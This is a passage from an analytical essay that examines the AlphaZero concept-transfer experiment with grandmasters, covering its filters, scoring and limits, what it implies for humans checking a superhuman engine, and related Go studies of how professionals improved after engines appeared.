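KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose only two moves are possible, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent. If the student starts with 10 and 90 per cent, the divergence is about 1.36. If training brings the student to 60 and 40 per cent, the divergence drops to about 0.09.

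After training, the researchers measured the overlap on the test prototypes, which the student had not seen. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, again using the teacher's moves. The student improved much more after training on a concept's prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it performed as well on the concept as AlphaZero did after 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play.

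The students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than the students trained on random positions. This supports using prototypes as training material, but it makes the gain less specific to the concept. If a student had learned only when to withdraw the queen and regroup, it should have improved little on unrelated positions. The prototypes seem to have taught something more general as well. Priming could have helped the grandmasters in a similarly general way.

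The student was also a very weak player by AlphaZero's standards. Schut and colleagues plot results for a checkpoint from step 16,000. In the training run that McGrath and colleagues studied, AlphaZero at step 16,000 had only a crude understanding of what the pieces were worth, and it lost all 100 games to the version from step 32,000. If the two training runs were comparable, the filter tested whether an idea could be taught to something like a beginner. Such a student misses many moves that any grandmaster would find, so an overlap below 0.2 is weak evidence that a concept is advanced. Better evidence has to come from the disagreement positions and the novelty filter.

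The student learned to match the teacher network's initial probabilities, while a grandmaster's answer counted as correct if it matched the move AlphaZero chose after searching. In both cases, success meant agreeing with AlphaZero in new positions. The filter therefore favored concepts that a learner could learn from the teacher, but it did not require the student to notice the teacher's bad moves.

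### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

The novelty filter is based on comparing AlphaZero's games with grandmaster games. Schut and colleagues fed positions from both through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activations. They then calculated the rank of each set of activations, the number of independent directions needed to describe it. The calculation used 17,184 positions, which is more than the number of dimensions in any layer, so the number of positions didn't limit the rank.

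| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster games | 730 | 7,857 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 6,771 |
| Highest possible rank | 7,616 | 16,384 | 16,384 |

Schut and colleagues searched for concepts in layers 19 and 23 because the network's activations there have a higher rank for AlphaZero's games than for human games, by 412 and 227 respectively. Layer 19 is the last layer in the main part of the network, and layer 23 belongs to the part that produces the move probabilities. In layer 19, the rank is 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, so at least 412 independent directions lie outside the space spanned by the human games. There is no sign in the raw input that AlphaZero's positions were more varied, since its rank is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games.

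To decide whether an individual concept was new, they calculated how well each set of games could reconstruct its vector:

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v_{c,l}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v_{c,l}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2$$

The vectors $u_i^h$ are basic directions derived from the human games, and the vectors $u_i^a$ are their equivalents from AlphaZero's games. The coefficients $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ weight $k$ directions from each set so that their sum is as close as possible to the concept vector. Each half of the formula measures the remaining error. A positive score means the error is smaller with the directions from AlphaZero's games than with those from the human games.

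Suppose a concept vector is $(3, 4)$ and each side may use one direction. If the human direction runs along the first axis, it can reproduce the 3 but not the 4, which leaves an error of 16. If AlphaZero's direction runs along the second axis, the error is 9. The score is 16 minus 9, or 7, which is positive, so the concept counts as new. The researchers calculated the score for several values of $k$ and kept a concept only if it was positive every time. They didn't use all the available directions because this would have favored AlphaZero's games, which have more of them.

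This is a reasonable way to avoid arguments over whether an idea is new, but it measures something narrower than novelty to people. Grandmaster games contain the plans that players carried out, and a player can know a plan but never use it because good opponents prevent it. The measurements also come from a network that trained entirely on its own games. It may represent positions from such games in finer detail, even where a human player would see nothing unfamiliar. A concept can also pass by a very small margin, because its score only has to be above zero.

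### How many concepts survived

The teachability filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts, and the novelty filter removed 27.1 per cent of those remaining. Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. The grandmasters then studied 13 concepts between them.

It isn't clear which concepts make up the discarded 97.6 per cent. Schut and colleagues attribute this figure to choosing the latest checkpoint with an overlap below 0.2. Read literally, this means they discarded concepts for which they found no checkpoint with low enough overlap to serve as the student. Most of the discarded concepts would then have been too easy, at least for a network, and the filter would have done little to select concepts that are easy to learn.

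That reading is hard to reconcile with a free choice of student. A network with random parameters picks its top move almost arbitrarily, and a typical position has around 30 legal moves, so it would agree with the teacher only a few per cent of the time. Almost every concept should therefore have an early checkpoint that qualifies. The literal reading makes more sense if the researchers used one fixed student for all concepts and discarded the concepts on which that student already agreed with the teacher too often.

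The figure may instead cover the entire filter, including concepts that the student failed to learn or learned no better than from random positions. In that case, the filter selected strongly for learnability. Some vectors may also have matched too few positions for both a training set and a test set. These explanations could all be partly true, and the published percentage doesn't show how much each contributed.

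The percentages also count vectors, and several vectors may represent the same idea. Schut and colleagues report in their preprint that when they later graphed how their concepts were related, they left out 580 of 1,371 vectors as near-duplicates, with correlations above 0.99. If the original candidates contained as many duplicates, there were far fewer separate ideas than vectors.

### What the filters do to the learning gain

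Suppose the researchers had started with 10,000 concepts, of which grandmasters could learn 1,000, and that a network was more likely to learn the concepts grandmasters could learn. The teachability filter might then pass 20 per cent of those 1,000, which is 200, and 0.44 per cent of the other 9,000, which is about 40. These 240 concepts would be 2.4 per cent of the total, which matches the published figures. Grandmasters could learn 83 per cent of the concepts that passed the filter, but only 10 per cent of the original 10,000.

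In general, if people can learn a share $p$ of all concepts, and the filter passes a share $a$ of those and a share $b$ of the others, the learnable share among the survivors is

$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

Very different values can produce the published attrition of 97.6 per cent. The table gives three invented cases.

| Share of all concepts that people can learn | Filter passes, of these | Filter passes, of the others | Learnable share among survivors |
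|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.44% | 83% |
| 80% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 80% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 10% |

In the top row, people can learn few of AlphaZero's concepts and the filter is good at finding them. In the middle row, people can learn most of the concepts and the filter makes no difference. It would be hard to distinguish these cases by studying only the concepts that passed the filter, even with a perfect measure of whether each of 13 concepts was learned. The bottom row fits the experiment less well, because only one or two of the 13 concepts would have been learnable, and each could have added at most four puzzles to the total. The total rose by 11, so chance, practice or priming would have had to account for much of the rise.

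The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people can learn. A later study could estimate this by also teaching a random sample of unfiltered concepts.

This selection doesn't make the gain less real. The researchers chose the concepts using a network's results, before the grandmasters had seen any puzzles, and the players still had to find moves in positions they didn't know. Discarding concepts on which the players did badly would have been far more serious, because that could produce an apparent gain by chance alone.

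The selection may also have made the task harder in some respects. The disagreement step favors ideas that AlphaZero learned late, and the novelty filter removes those that human games represent well. A random sample of AlphaZero's concepts would probably include many that a grandmaster already knows, which would leave less room for a gain but be easier to follow.

It is also uncertain how closely a network's learning resembles a person's. Schut and colleagues caution in the preprint that what a network can be taught may differ from what people can be taught. The student network in the filter adjusted its parameters over 50 passes through the examples, whereas a grandmaster had a few minutes with each. The grandmasters' scores also fell on 2 of the 13 concepts, which hints that passing the filter did not guarantee that people could learn a concept. If the filter predicts human learning poorly,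 it also distorts the result less.

Selecting which concepts to teach is reasonable in a proof of concept. One convincing example would be enough to show that people can learn something from AlphaZero's internal representations, and teaching vectors that fit only a single position would waste a world champion's time. The selection is a problem only when someone uses the result to argue that people can generally keep up with a superhuman system's ideas.

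### Ideas that the method can't represent

Before applying either filter, the researchers had already limited their search to linear concepts, meaning those that a weighted sum of activations can express. Schut and colleagues call linearity a strong assumption but say a surprising amount of evidence supports it. For example, McGrath and colleagues used weighted sums to recover many familiar chess concepts, at least in part, from AlphaZero's network.

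The assumption can fail for bishops of opposite colors. Suppose each side has one bishop. One activation is 1 if White's bishop moves on light squares and 0 if it moves on dark squares, and a second activation does the same for Black's bishop. The bishops have opposite colors when exactly one of the two activations is 1. No weighted sum can score both (1, 0) and (0, 1) above both (0, 0) and (1, 1), because the scores for the first pair always add up to the same total as the scores for the second.

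A later layer can combine the two activations into a single new one, and a linear search of that layer would then find the concept. The method therefore misses only concepts that the network doesn't represent linearly in any layer the researchers examined, and nobody knows how many of these there are.

The method also assigns one concept to each plan. Schut and colleagues note that a plan may involve several concepts, and they leave the relations between them to future work. A knight retreat may save the knight from exchange, attack a pawn and clear a file for a rook, and a grandmaster may play it only because it does all three. A vector that captures one of these reasons leaves out part of the explanation, while a vector that captures all three may not represent a single unit of knowledge.

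### Whether a vector is one concept

The researchers had trouble saying what the puzzles for a concept had in common. One concept they describe in detail includes the bishop move that provokes a pawn weakness and prepares a queen sacrifice. In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move. Five moves later, in one continuation, White pushes the pawn in front of the king two squares, where Black's queen can take it with check. White gives up the pawn to open the position, and AlphaZero's line ends with White better.

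Schut and colleagues say that both puzzles feature a quiet move that improves a piece's position and prepares an unusual sacrifice. They describe the concept itself even more broadly, as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic aims and to prevent the opponent's plans. This description would fit many good chess games, and they concede that it may not be clear what makes these examples a distinct concept. They also argue that ordinary words inevitably make a new idea sound like an old one, and that a truly new concept may need a new term.

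Difficulty in defining a concept can't count as evidence that the concept is deep, because the same difficulty would arise if the vector matched positions with little in common. The argument still has some force, since chess players recognised patterns long before they had names for all of them, and a student can learn a pattern from examples without being able to define it.

The graph of related concepts doesn't settle how to interpret these concepts. The researchers used it to connect AlphaZero's concepts with known ones, such as space (how much of the board a side controls). The concept behind the two puzzles had a positive link to space in one direction and a negative link in the other. The researchers explain that the positive link arises because the plan increases space, and the negative link because space is easier to increase when there is little of it. Both explanations are plausible,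 but an interpretation that fits either a positive or a negative link is hard to refute.

Unrelated positions could end up in the same group by coincidence. If a vector had nothing to do with a position, each of ten inequalities would be roughly a coin toss, and all ten would hold in about one position in 1,000. A set of 3,974 positions would then contain about four accidental prototypes. The real number would be higher, because consecutive positions differ by only one move, so their scores tend to agree. The teachability filter offers some protection, since a student shouldn't learn much about one accidental prototype from another. But the student also improved on random positions, so some of its progress didn't depend on a shared idea.

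A vector might instead track how good a position is for one side. Such a vector could satisfy many of the inequalities, because AlphaZero chooses lines with a better expected result. Its prototypes would have little in common except that AlphaZero found a strong line in each. The novelty filter might remove such vectors, since human games also contain many good and bad positions, but it wasn't designed to do so.

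Even a vector that picks out a real feature may not explain the choice of move. McGrath and colleagues note that such methods find correlations, and that a network can contain information it doesn't use. For example, they could predict imbalance, a measure based on the mix of pieces on each side, from the network's early layers but not from the last layer of its main part. Imbalance also added little to explaining AlphaZero's evaluations. To test whether a concept influences a choice, a researcher could alter the activations along its vector and see whether AlphaZero then chose another line.

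Schut, the experiment's lead author, later examined the problem in image classifiers in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025). Schut varied how often two features occurred together in artificial images of shapes. When red objects were more often triangles, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" became more alike. A standard test then rated redness as more important for recognizing striped triangles, although color is not part of their definition. In a network trained on photographs, vectors for "striped" were also inconsistent across layers.

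These vectors came from images sorted by whether they contained a feature, while the chess vectors came from comparisons between lines of play, so the problems may take a different form in AlphaZero. But chess features also tend to occur together. For example, a side with more space usually has more active pieces. Schut and colleagues compared each preferred line with rejected lines that branched off at different depths to reduce the risk of mixing several ideas. This narrows the choice of vectors, but two features that rise together along every preferred line will still be hard to separate.

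This uncertainty affects how to interpret the learning gain because the teaching was organised by concept. If a concept's puzzles have little in common, a higher score on them can't come from learning a shared idea and must have another explanation, such as priming. Strong players could help test whether the puzzles have something in common by sorting the published ones into groups without knowing which vector produced each. If their groups matched the vectors more often than chance would predict, that would be evidence that people could see a similarity, even if they couldn't name it.

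### Why the discarded concepts matter for oversight

A person who supervises an engine has to judge whatever it recommends, including moves based on concepts that would not have been selected for teaching. If people can learn only a selected few of AlphaZero's concepts, they may have little basis for judging the rest of its play. The 98 per cent figure is a percentage of vectors, and some vectors may affect many more moves than others, so it does not show that 98 per cent of AlphaZero's moves are beyond human supervision.

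Many of the discarded vectors probably make no difference to oversight, because they nearly duplicate other vectors or represent ideas common in human games, which are already available to a strong player. The vectors to worry about are those that often influence AlphaZero's choices but that neither a student network nor a person can learn from examples. The published figures don't show whether these make up most of the discarded 97.6 per cent or almost none of it.

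People can also check some moves without knowing the concept behind them. If a recommended retreat loses a piece in three moves, a grandmaster can calculate the refutation. A slow plan, such as withdrawing the queen from an attack to regroup on the other side of the board, is much harder to check. Its benefit may appear only after many moves, and there may be no short line that proves it right or wrong. The player then has to rely on a general understanding of the position, which would be incomplete if the plan depended on an idea that people can't learn.

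The filters also don't test whether a concept is sound. Suppose AlphaZero regularly overestimates a certain knight retreat. The student's training rewards it for copying the teacher, so it can learn the mistake as easily as a good idea. Strong players would tend to avoid the retreat, so it would be rare in grandmaster games, and the novelty filter could classify it as new knowledge. Removing positions with unreliable engine evaluations lowers this risk, but a mistake AlphaZero makes consistently could still pass both filters.

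## What the scoring and the players' comments say about checking

Schut and colleagues give the scoring rule in an appendix to their preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap: Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023). A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move and did not give wrong reasoning for it. This brings the test a little closer to checking, since a player who checks a move needs sound reasons for accepting it.

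### Right moves for the wrong reasons

Players could answer with one move or a ranked list of candidates, and they also wrote down their thinking. These notes make it harder to score by luck. A player who has narrowed a position to three moves and can't decide between them will pick AlphaZero's move about one time in three. The answer gets no credit if the notes show a guess or a plan that doesn't work.

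The rule doesn't specify who judged the reasoning or by what standard. For example, the bishop move to g5 provokes a pawn weakness, but it also attacks a black knight. A player might choose it for the attack alone, without seeing that driving the bishop away will expose Black's king. A strict judge would call this reasoning wrong, while a lenient one would call it incomplete and give the point.

AlphaZero can't settle such cases, because it gives moves without reasons. A judge could compare the player's notes with AlphaZero's continuations, or with someone's explanation of them. Schut and colleagues wrote explanations for some of the puzzles but warn that these may not capture the full depth of the ideas. In the discussion under *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, several chess players looked at two puzzles for one concept and couldn't say what the puzzles had in common. If players can learn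 an idea without being able to describe it, a judge who requires a clear explanation will fail some players who have learned it.

The judging could also affect the learning gain. By the second test, the players had spent an hour with AlphaZero's solutions and knew what its moves tend to aim for. This may have made their notes more convincing, especially to a judge who knew which test they came from. Each answer in the second test is worth about 2 percentage points, so a judge who was too generous with three of them would have raised the gain from 16 points to 22. The published table gives only the totals and the answers remain private, so readers can't tell how many right moves, if any, were denied credit because of the player's reasoning.

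The clause also gives no credit for good reasoning behind a wrong move, although wrong reasoning can lose a player the point for a right one. A player who sees the whole plan but starts it with the wrong move gets the same score as one who sees none of it.

### An answer key with few mistakes in it

The researchers passed the candidate positions through four filters before showing any puzzles to the players. According to the preprint, this removed positions that AlphaZero evaluated unreliably. Otherwise, some "solutions" would have been mistakes, and a player who found something better would have lost a point for it.

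Engines misjudge some positions. A well-known example is the fortress, where one side has fewer pieces but has arranged them so that the opponent can't break through. An engine may report a large advantage for dozens of moves while the side with more pieces makes no progress. A grandmaster can often see that the position is a draw, so a human supervisor might correct a stronger player here. A filter for unreliable evaluations will tend to remove such positions.

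The players studied 52 solutions between them in the teaching phase. If 1 per cent of the remaining solutions were unsound, the players would have seen an average of about 0.5 unsound solutions between them, so even perfect checkers would have had almost nothing to catch.

This is not a flaw in a test of whether people can learn AlphaZero's ideas, because such a test needs an answer key that is as sound as possible.

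### A queen sacrifice that depends on one pawn

The move 9.Bg5 (White's bishop to g5 on move 9) belongs to a concept that one grandmaster seems to have learned. That grandmaster's score rose from zero to two out of four puzzles.

The line that justifies the move is fairly easy to follow. After the bishop provokes the pawn and retreats, the two sides play seven moves between them, six of which are captures. White gives up a queen and a knight, worth 12 points by the usual count, for two knights, a bishop and a pawn, worth 10. This leaves White two points behind but with lasting pressure against a weakened king.

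A grandmaster can calculate this sequence without help. The hard part is judging whether the pressure at the end is worth two points, which it is only if the black pawn is on h6 rather than h7. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* also gives a quieter reason to provoke the pawn. If White develops the bishop directly, Black can exchange a pair of knights, move the other knight aside and advance the f-pawn with a good position. That advance is less effective when Black's h-pawn is on h6.

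The two versions of the position could almost serve as a test of checking. A player who can check the queen sacrifice will accept it in one version and refuse it in the other, while a player who has only picked up a taste for giving up the queen when the bishops become strong will like it in both. The scoring did not test for this difference because players never had to turn down an unsound sacrifice that AlphaZero recommended, so solving two puzzles out of four could reflect either kind of learning.

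In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero plays the queen to d2, a quiet move that prepares an odd pawn sacrifice. The same grandmaster missed the move but then explained that it keeps a black knight out of e4, protects f4, and puts the queen on a better square in case White later pushes the b-pawn. The grandmaster also identified a rook move in AlphaZero's line as the point after which White can concentrate on that push, and called the plan "not natural".

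These reasons are about the position on the board, and another player could verify each one. The comment is therefore better evidence of checking than the general praise Schut and colleagues quote, such as "clever" and "very interesting", which a player might offer about any surprising move by a famous engine. But the grandmaster already knew the answer when writing the comment. Most moves by a strong engine do several useful things, and so do many bad moves. We would have to see what the same player wrote about a quiet queen move that was a mistake to find out whether the explanation came from checking.

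### Space, a familiar idea that was hard to apply

One player failed to learn a concept related to gaining space. The preprint illustrates the concept with two pawn advances by White, 33.g4 on one side of the board and 18.a4 on the other.

Every serious chess player knows that advancing a pawn gains space. The pawn takes squares away from the opponent's pieces and gives the player's own pieces more room behind it. But it also stops guarding the squares it guarded before, and it can't move back. A player who misses such a move may understand the idea but think the weakened squares matter more than the space gained.

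The failure may therefore mean that the player couldn't tell which positions favor the advance, but it doesn't show that the player would have rejected a recommendation to play it. A grandmaster shown the advance might agree that it gains useful space, look for a way to attack the squares behind the pawn, find none, and accept the move.

A bad advance might be much harder to reject than a bad queen sacrifice. The queen sacrifice also helps only in the long run, but a player can at least calculate the captures and judge the resulting position. Extra space often helps only after the opponent's pieces have run out of good squares, perhaps twenty moves later. A player can't prove the advance right with a short line, and often can't prove it wrong with one either. The player has to rely on general judgement about when space is worth the concessions it requires, and in these puzzles that judgement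 differed from AlphaZero's.

### A pawn move that a grandmaster called wrong

The clearest disagreement in the comments is about 58...g4, a one-square pawn push by Black (the dots mark a Black move). A grandmaster called it "practically definitely a wrong move" (the preprint quotes this in an appendix).

This player was clearly not deferring. Whether the remark is evidence of checking depends partly on what "practically" means. It can mean "almost", in which case the player thought the move was very likely a mistake. Chess players also use "practical" for what works in a real game, against an opponent who is short of time and can make mistakes. If the player meant it that way, they may have accepted that the move is sound but still thought it a poor choice for a human.

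Schut and colleagues also mention that AlphaZero trained to play optimally, while people play competitively and can take advantage of an opponent's limited strength, time or energy. Suppose two moves both lead to a draw with correct play. The draw is obvious after the first, but after the second the opponent has to find five difficult moves in a row, with a 90 per cent chance of finding each. The opponent will find all five about 59 per cent of the time, so the second move wins about four games in ten. A player who assumes perfect replies has no reason to prefer it.

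If the player meant that the move was objectively bad, the objection was probably mistaken, since the position had passed the filter for unreliable evaluations. The objection would count as successful checking only if the player could show a reply that causes trouble and a longer analysis confirmed that it does. An objection about practical chances could be justified even if AlphaZero's evaluation was correct.

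When players are scored by agreement, one who declines to push the pawn gets no credit, whether the reason is a miscalculation, a different aim or a real flaw in AlphaZero's move. If the puzzles had included many engine mistakes, a player who became better at spotting them would have lost points. Filtering the positions largely prevented that, but only by leaving out the cases where disagreeing with the engine would have been most valuable.

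### A drawn ending with several good moves

In another position, AlphaZero plays 65.Rd1, moving a rook to the square d1. The ending is a draw, and several moves serve equally well.

None of the four filters in the grandmaster experiment required a single best move. By convention, a puzzle should have an unambiguous solution, according to a chess column in The Spectator Australia. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues trained a system to compose puzzles and rewarded it for making the solution unique. Nenad Tomašev worked on both projects.

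Comparing AlphaZero's preferred line with a rejected one didn't guarantee a single best move either, because a third line could be just as good as the preferred one.

If four moves hold a draw, a player who understands the ending completely and picks one at random has a one in four chance of matching AlphaZero's choice, and the scoring would mark the other three moves wrong. The number of such ties is unknown, but each one pushed the scores below the players' real understanding.

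Because the researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, ties should have lowered both scores about equally on average, but they could still have contributed to the gain. After an hour with AlphaZero's solutions, a player may have picked up its habits, such as placing rooks on certain squares. The player would then match AlphaZero's choice among equal moves more often and score higher without playing better chess. In that case, the player would only have absorbed a preference that doesn't affect the result.

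One could avoid most of this problem by accepting every move that a long engine analysis rates about as highly as AlphaZero's. Someone would still need to judge the player's reasons, but no player would lose a point for choosing a different way to draw.

### Moves that players considered and turned down

In the second test, players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. The preprint discusses these cases under the heading of overthinking. The score counts them as failures, the same as if the player had never thought of the move.

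These answers are some of the most informative in the experiment for a study of checking. The players judged a candidate move from the board, without an engine evaluation, and rejected it. Most of these rejections were probably errors, since the solutions had passed the reliability filter.

Some may not have been, since a player could have seen that two moves were equally good and picked the other one. In other cases, the teaching may have left the player temporarily suspicious of ordinary-looking moves. The full notes could help distinguish these cases. They would also show how often players turned down a good move in the first test, before they had any reason to overthink.

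If a player thought of AlphaZero's move on six puzzles but chose it on four, the score understates how much the player had improved at noticing such moves. The player's judgement in choosing between candidate moves had improved less. Supervision depends mainly on that judgement, because the engine supplies the candidate.

### From finding a move to checking one

Anyone who can find AlphaZero's move can arguably also check it, because checking takes less work. To find the best move, a player has to compare several candidates and look at the replies to each, but to check that a recommended move is not a blunder, the player needs to look only at the replies to that move.

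The experiment gives this argument some support. The players answered without help in positions they had not seen, so they couldn't have repeated a memorised move. They were also strong enough to calculate the lines, and the clause about wrong reasoning should have removed some of the guesses. The grandmaster who faced the bishop puzzle missed the move, but a player who found a move like that unaided and could explain the sacrifice would almost certainly have some ability to judge similar sacrifices.

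But the argument covers only the puzzles that the players solved. On the rest, a supervisor would be looking at a recommended move that they had not found and might not understand. Checking is also not always easier than finding. To confirm that a move is the best one, a player still has to weigh it against the alternatives, and *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* points out that this can be the harder part. The players who considered AlphaZero's move and rejected it had found the right move but failed to recognize that it was better than the alternatives.

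One simple way for players to check a move is to reject it if they would not have played it themselves. After the teaching, the players agreed with AlphaZero on 24 of 51 puzzles, or 47 per cent. If all of AlphaZero's moves were sound, this rule would have wrongly rejected the other 53 per cent.

To see how useful the rule would be, let $a$ be the share of sound moves that the player would also have chosen, $u$ the share of recommendations that are unsound, and $q$ the share of unsound moves that the player would also have chosen. The probability that a rejected move really is unsound is

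$$P(\text{unsound} \mid \text{rejected}) = \frac{u(1-q)}{u(1-q) + (1-u)(1-a)}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are unsound. The values of $a$ are the players' scores before and after the teaching, assuming every solution was sound. The values of $u$ and $q$ are invented.

| | Sound moves the player would choose ($a$) | Engine's mistakes the player would share ($q$) | Sound moves rejected, of 990 | Unsound moves rejected, of 10 | Share of rejections that are correct |
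|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before teaching | 25% | 10% | 743 | 9 | 1.2% |
| After teaching, sharing few mistakes | 47% | 10% | 524 | 9 | 1.7% |
| After teaching, sharing many mistakes | 47% | 60% | 524 | 4 | 0.8% |

In the first two rows, the learning gain helps, but the supervisor still raises more than fifty false alarms for every real one. In the bottom row, the player has absorbed AlphaZero's way of choosing moves, including its mistakes. The player's puzzle score is the same as in the row above, but the rule catches fewer than half as many bad moves. A learning gain could therefore leave a person worse at supervising the engine. The experiment doesn't estimate $q$, because puzzles with sound solutions can't show how often a player would make the same unsound choice as the engine.

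The rule does better on the moves the player accepts. In the middle row, the player accepts about 467 moves, and only one is unsound. That is about 0.2 per cent, compared with 1 per cent of all the recommendations. When a strong player independently arrives at the engine's move, that is good reason to trust it more, provided the two tend to make different mistakes.

The 53 per cent figure also comes from unusually difficult positions, in which even a slightly weaker version of AlphaZero chose another move. In ordinary games, grandmasters would choose the same move as AlphaZero much more often, and the rule would raise fewer false alarms. But a supervisor is needed most in positions like the puzzles, where the engine's choice is surprising.

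A sensible grandmaster would search for a refutation of the engine's line and reject the move only if she found one, rather than use such a crude rule. The teaching phase came fairly close to this situation. The players had missed 39 of the 52 puzzles in the first test, and now they saw AlphaZero's answers. Schut and colleagues report that the grandmasters generally appreciated the ideas, and one described a solution as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

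This suggests that the players could often recognise a good move they had failed to find, and that they would have rejected far fewer than 53 per cent of the sound moves if they had seen AlphaZero's analysis first. But they knew the solutions came from an engine much stronger than they were, and nearly all of them were probably sound. A player who checked every line and one who believed whatever AlphaZero suggested would both have accepted almost everything.

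## Other evidence that people learn from game engines

The grandmaster experiment had four players and no control group, and the researchers had filtered the concepts in advance. Larger studies of Go and chess avoid some of these limitations. Professional Go players chose clearly better moves after superhuman engines became available in 2017, and memorised openings probably don't explain all of the improvement. The evidence from top-level chess is weaker. None of these studies was designed to measure whether people could catch an engine's mistakes.

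### Professional Go after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and compete for territory. Computers played it at amateur level until March 2016, when AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Professionals couldn't train with AlphaGo because its developer, DeepMind, published an article about how it worked but didn't release the program. But in February 2017, the public program Leela switched to a similar method and became stronger than any human. A new version, Leela Zero, followed a few months later.

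Professional matches don't allow engines during play, so any improvement after 2017 had to come from what players had learned beforehand. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, looked for one in 24,973 major games that 1,241 professionals played between 2015 and 2019. They examined the first thirty moves of each game, fifteen by each player, and calculated

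$$\text{Move quality}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{n=1}^{15}\left(w_n^{\text{player}}-w_n^{\text{engine}}\right)$$

Here $w_n^{\text{player}}$ is the probability of winning after the player's $n$th move, and $w_n^{\text{engine}}$ is the probability after the engine's top move, both as estimated by Leela Zero. A player who always picks the engine's top move scores zero, and worse moves make the score negative.

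Before Leela's release, each move reduced the player's winning probability by an average of 2.47 percentage points. Afterwards, the average loss was 0.756 points smaller, a reduction of about 30 per cent. Over a player's fifteen moves, the total loss fell from about 37 points to 26. The opponent's mistakes also raised the player's winning probability, so the net loss was smaller than these totals. Players also made about a third fewer serious errors, which Choi and colleagues define as moves that lower winning probability by ten points or more.

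Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, covered a much longer period with a different engine, KataGo. They used it to evaluate 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, taken from the first sixty moves of each game. They scored each move by subtracting from 100 the percentage points by which its win rate fell short of that of KataGo's choice. If KataGo's choice would win 50 per cent of the time and the player's 47 per cent, the player scored 97. Scores changed comparatively little for 66 years and then rose by about 0.6 points, which is close to the improvement Choi and colleagues found.

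The two studies also agree that players changed how they opened the game. In each game, Shin and colleagues identified the first move that made the sequence of play historically new. After the engines arrived, these moves came earlier in the game and improved from about 0.61 points below other moves to about 0.09 below.

Shin and colleagues suggest that engines improved play by encouraging players to try new moves. New moves can't directly account for much of the overall rise, because only one of the sixty moves in each game counts as the novel one. Its extra gain of about 0.5 points adds less than 0.01 points to the average for the game. Novelty could matter more indirectly, if a player who tries a new move also thinks harder about the moves that follow.

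Players may also have abandoned the old sequences and converged on the same new ones. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined eight-move opening patterns in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They found that professionals significantly changed which patterns they adopted, and the paper's subtitle describes the result as advancing knowledge while reducing diversity. One would expect less diversity if the players were all learning from the same source.

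### Whether the engines caused the improvement

Nobody randomly assigned professionals to study with an engine, and Choi and colleagues had no records of who used one. There may now be few serious players who don't use one. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* describes the programs as ubiquitous in serious study. Researchers therefore have to compare groups that probably used engines more with groups that probably used them less.

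Choi and colleagues compared players under 27 with older ones because they expected the younger players to take up engines more readily. Before 2017, the two groups chose moves of similar quality and showed no sign of diverging. After the release, the younger players improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than the older ones. Young professionals may improve faster anyway as they gain experience, but that gap should have appeared before the release too. Choi and colleagues also found less improvement in Japan, where AlphaGo attracted little interest, than in China and South Korea.

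*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment, also by Shin, that comes closer to having a control group. Some Go players were serving in the South Korean army when the new engines came out. They had no access to the engines and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The soldiers presumably also had less time for Go, so access to engines was not the only difference. But together with the sudden change in 2017 and the differences between age groups and countries, the result makes it hard to think of another plausible cause of the improvement.

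Players might have improved because they practised more, rather than because they learned anything new from the engines. Choi and colleagues tested this with an earlier program, Crazy Stone, and found no improvement after its release in 2015. This is weak evidence against the practice explanation, because few professionals would have wanted to practise with Crazy Stone. Its rating was just below 2,000, compared with about 3,800 for the best humans. A fairer comparison would need an engine about as strong as the players but with a conventional style, and Go never really had one.

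### Memorised openings and new decisions

A professional can memorise an engine's opening and reproduce it in a tournament. The moves will score well even if the player doesn't understand why they are good. To test whether a player's own decisions have improved, researchers need positions whose answers the player couldn't have memorised.

Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40 per cent of moves that matched KataGo's choice and found that the remaining moves also improved. They take this as evidence that players did more than memorise. However, removing the matches can create an improvement by itself. Suppose a player misses the best move in 200 positions, losing 6 points in each of 100 and 2 points in each of the other 100, for an average loss of 4 points. The player then memorises the answers to half of the 6-point positions. Those 50 positions are now removed as matches, and the average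 loss over the other 150 is only 3.3 points, even though the player chooses no better moves in them.

Later moves are a better test. By move 21, 99 per cent of the games no longer matched any earlier game, yet decision quality also rose for moves 21 to 50. Players can't have memorised the best move for all these positions. They may still have memorised parts of them, because Go players learn standard sequences for a single corner and use them while the rest of the board varies. Learning an engine's improved corner sequence could therefore raise a player's score on move 25 of a new game.

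In another test, Shin and colleagues looked at how players replied when an opponent first departed from KataGo's preferred moves. These replies had improved as well, although a player who had memorised only the engine's main line would not know what to play. This rules out the simplest kind of memorisation but not thorough preparation, since a player can enter a likely deviation into an engine beforehand and look up the best answer.

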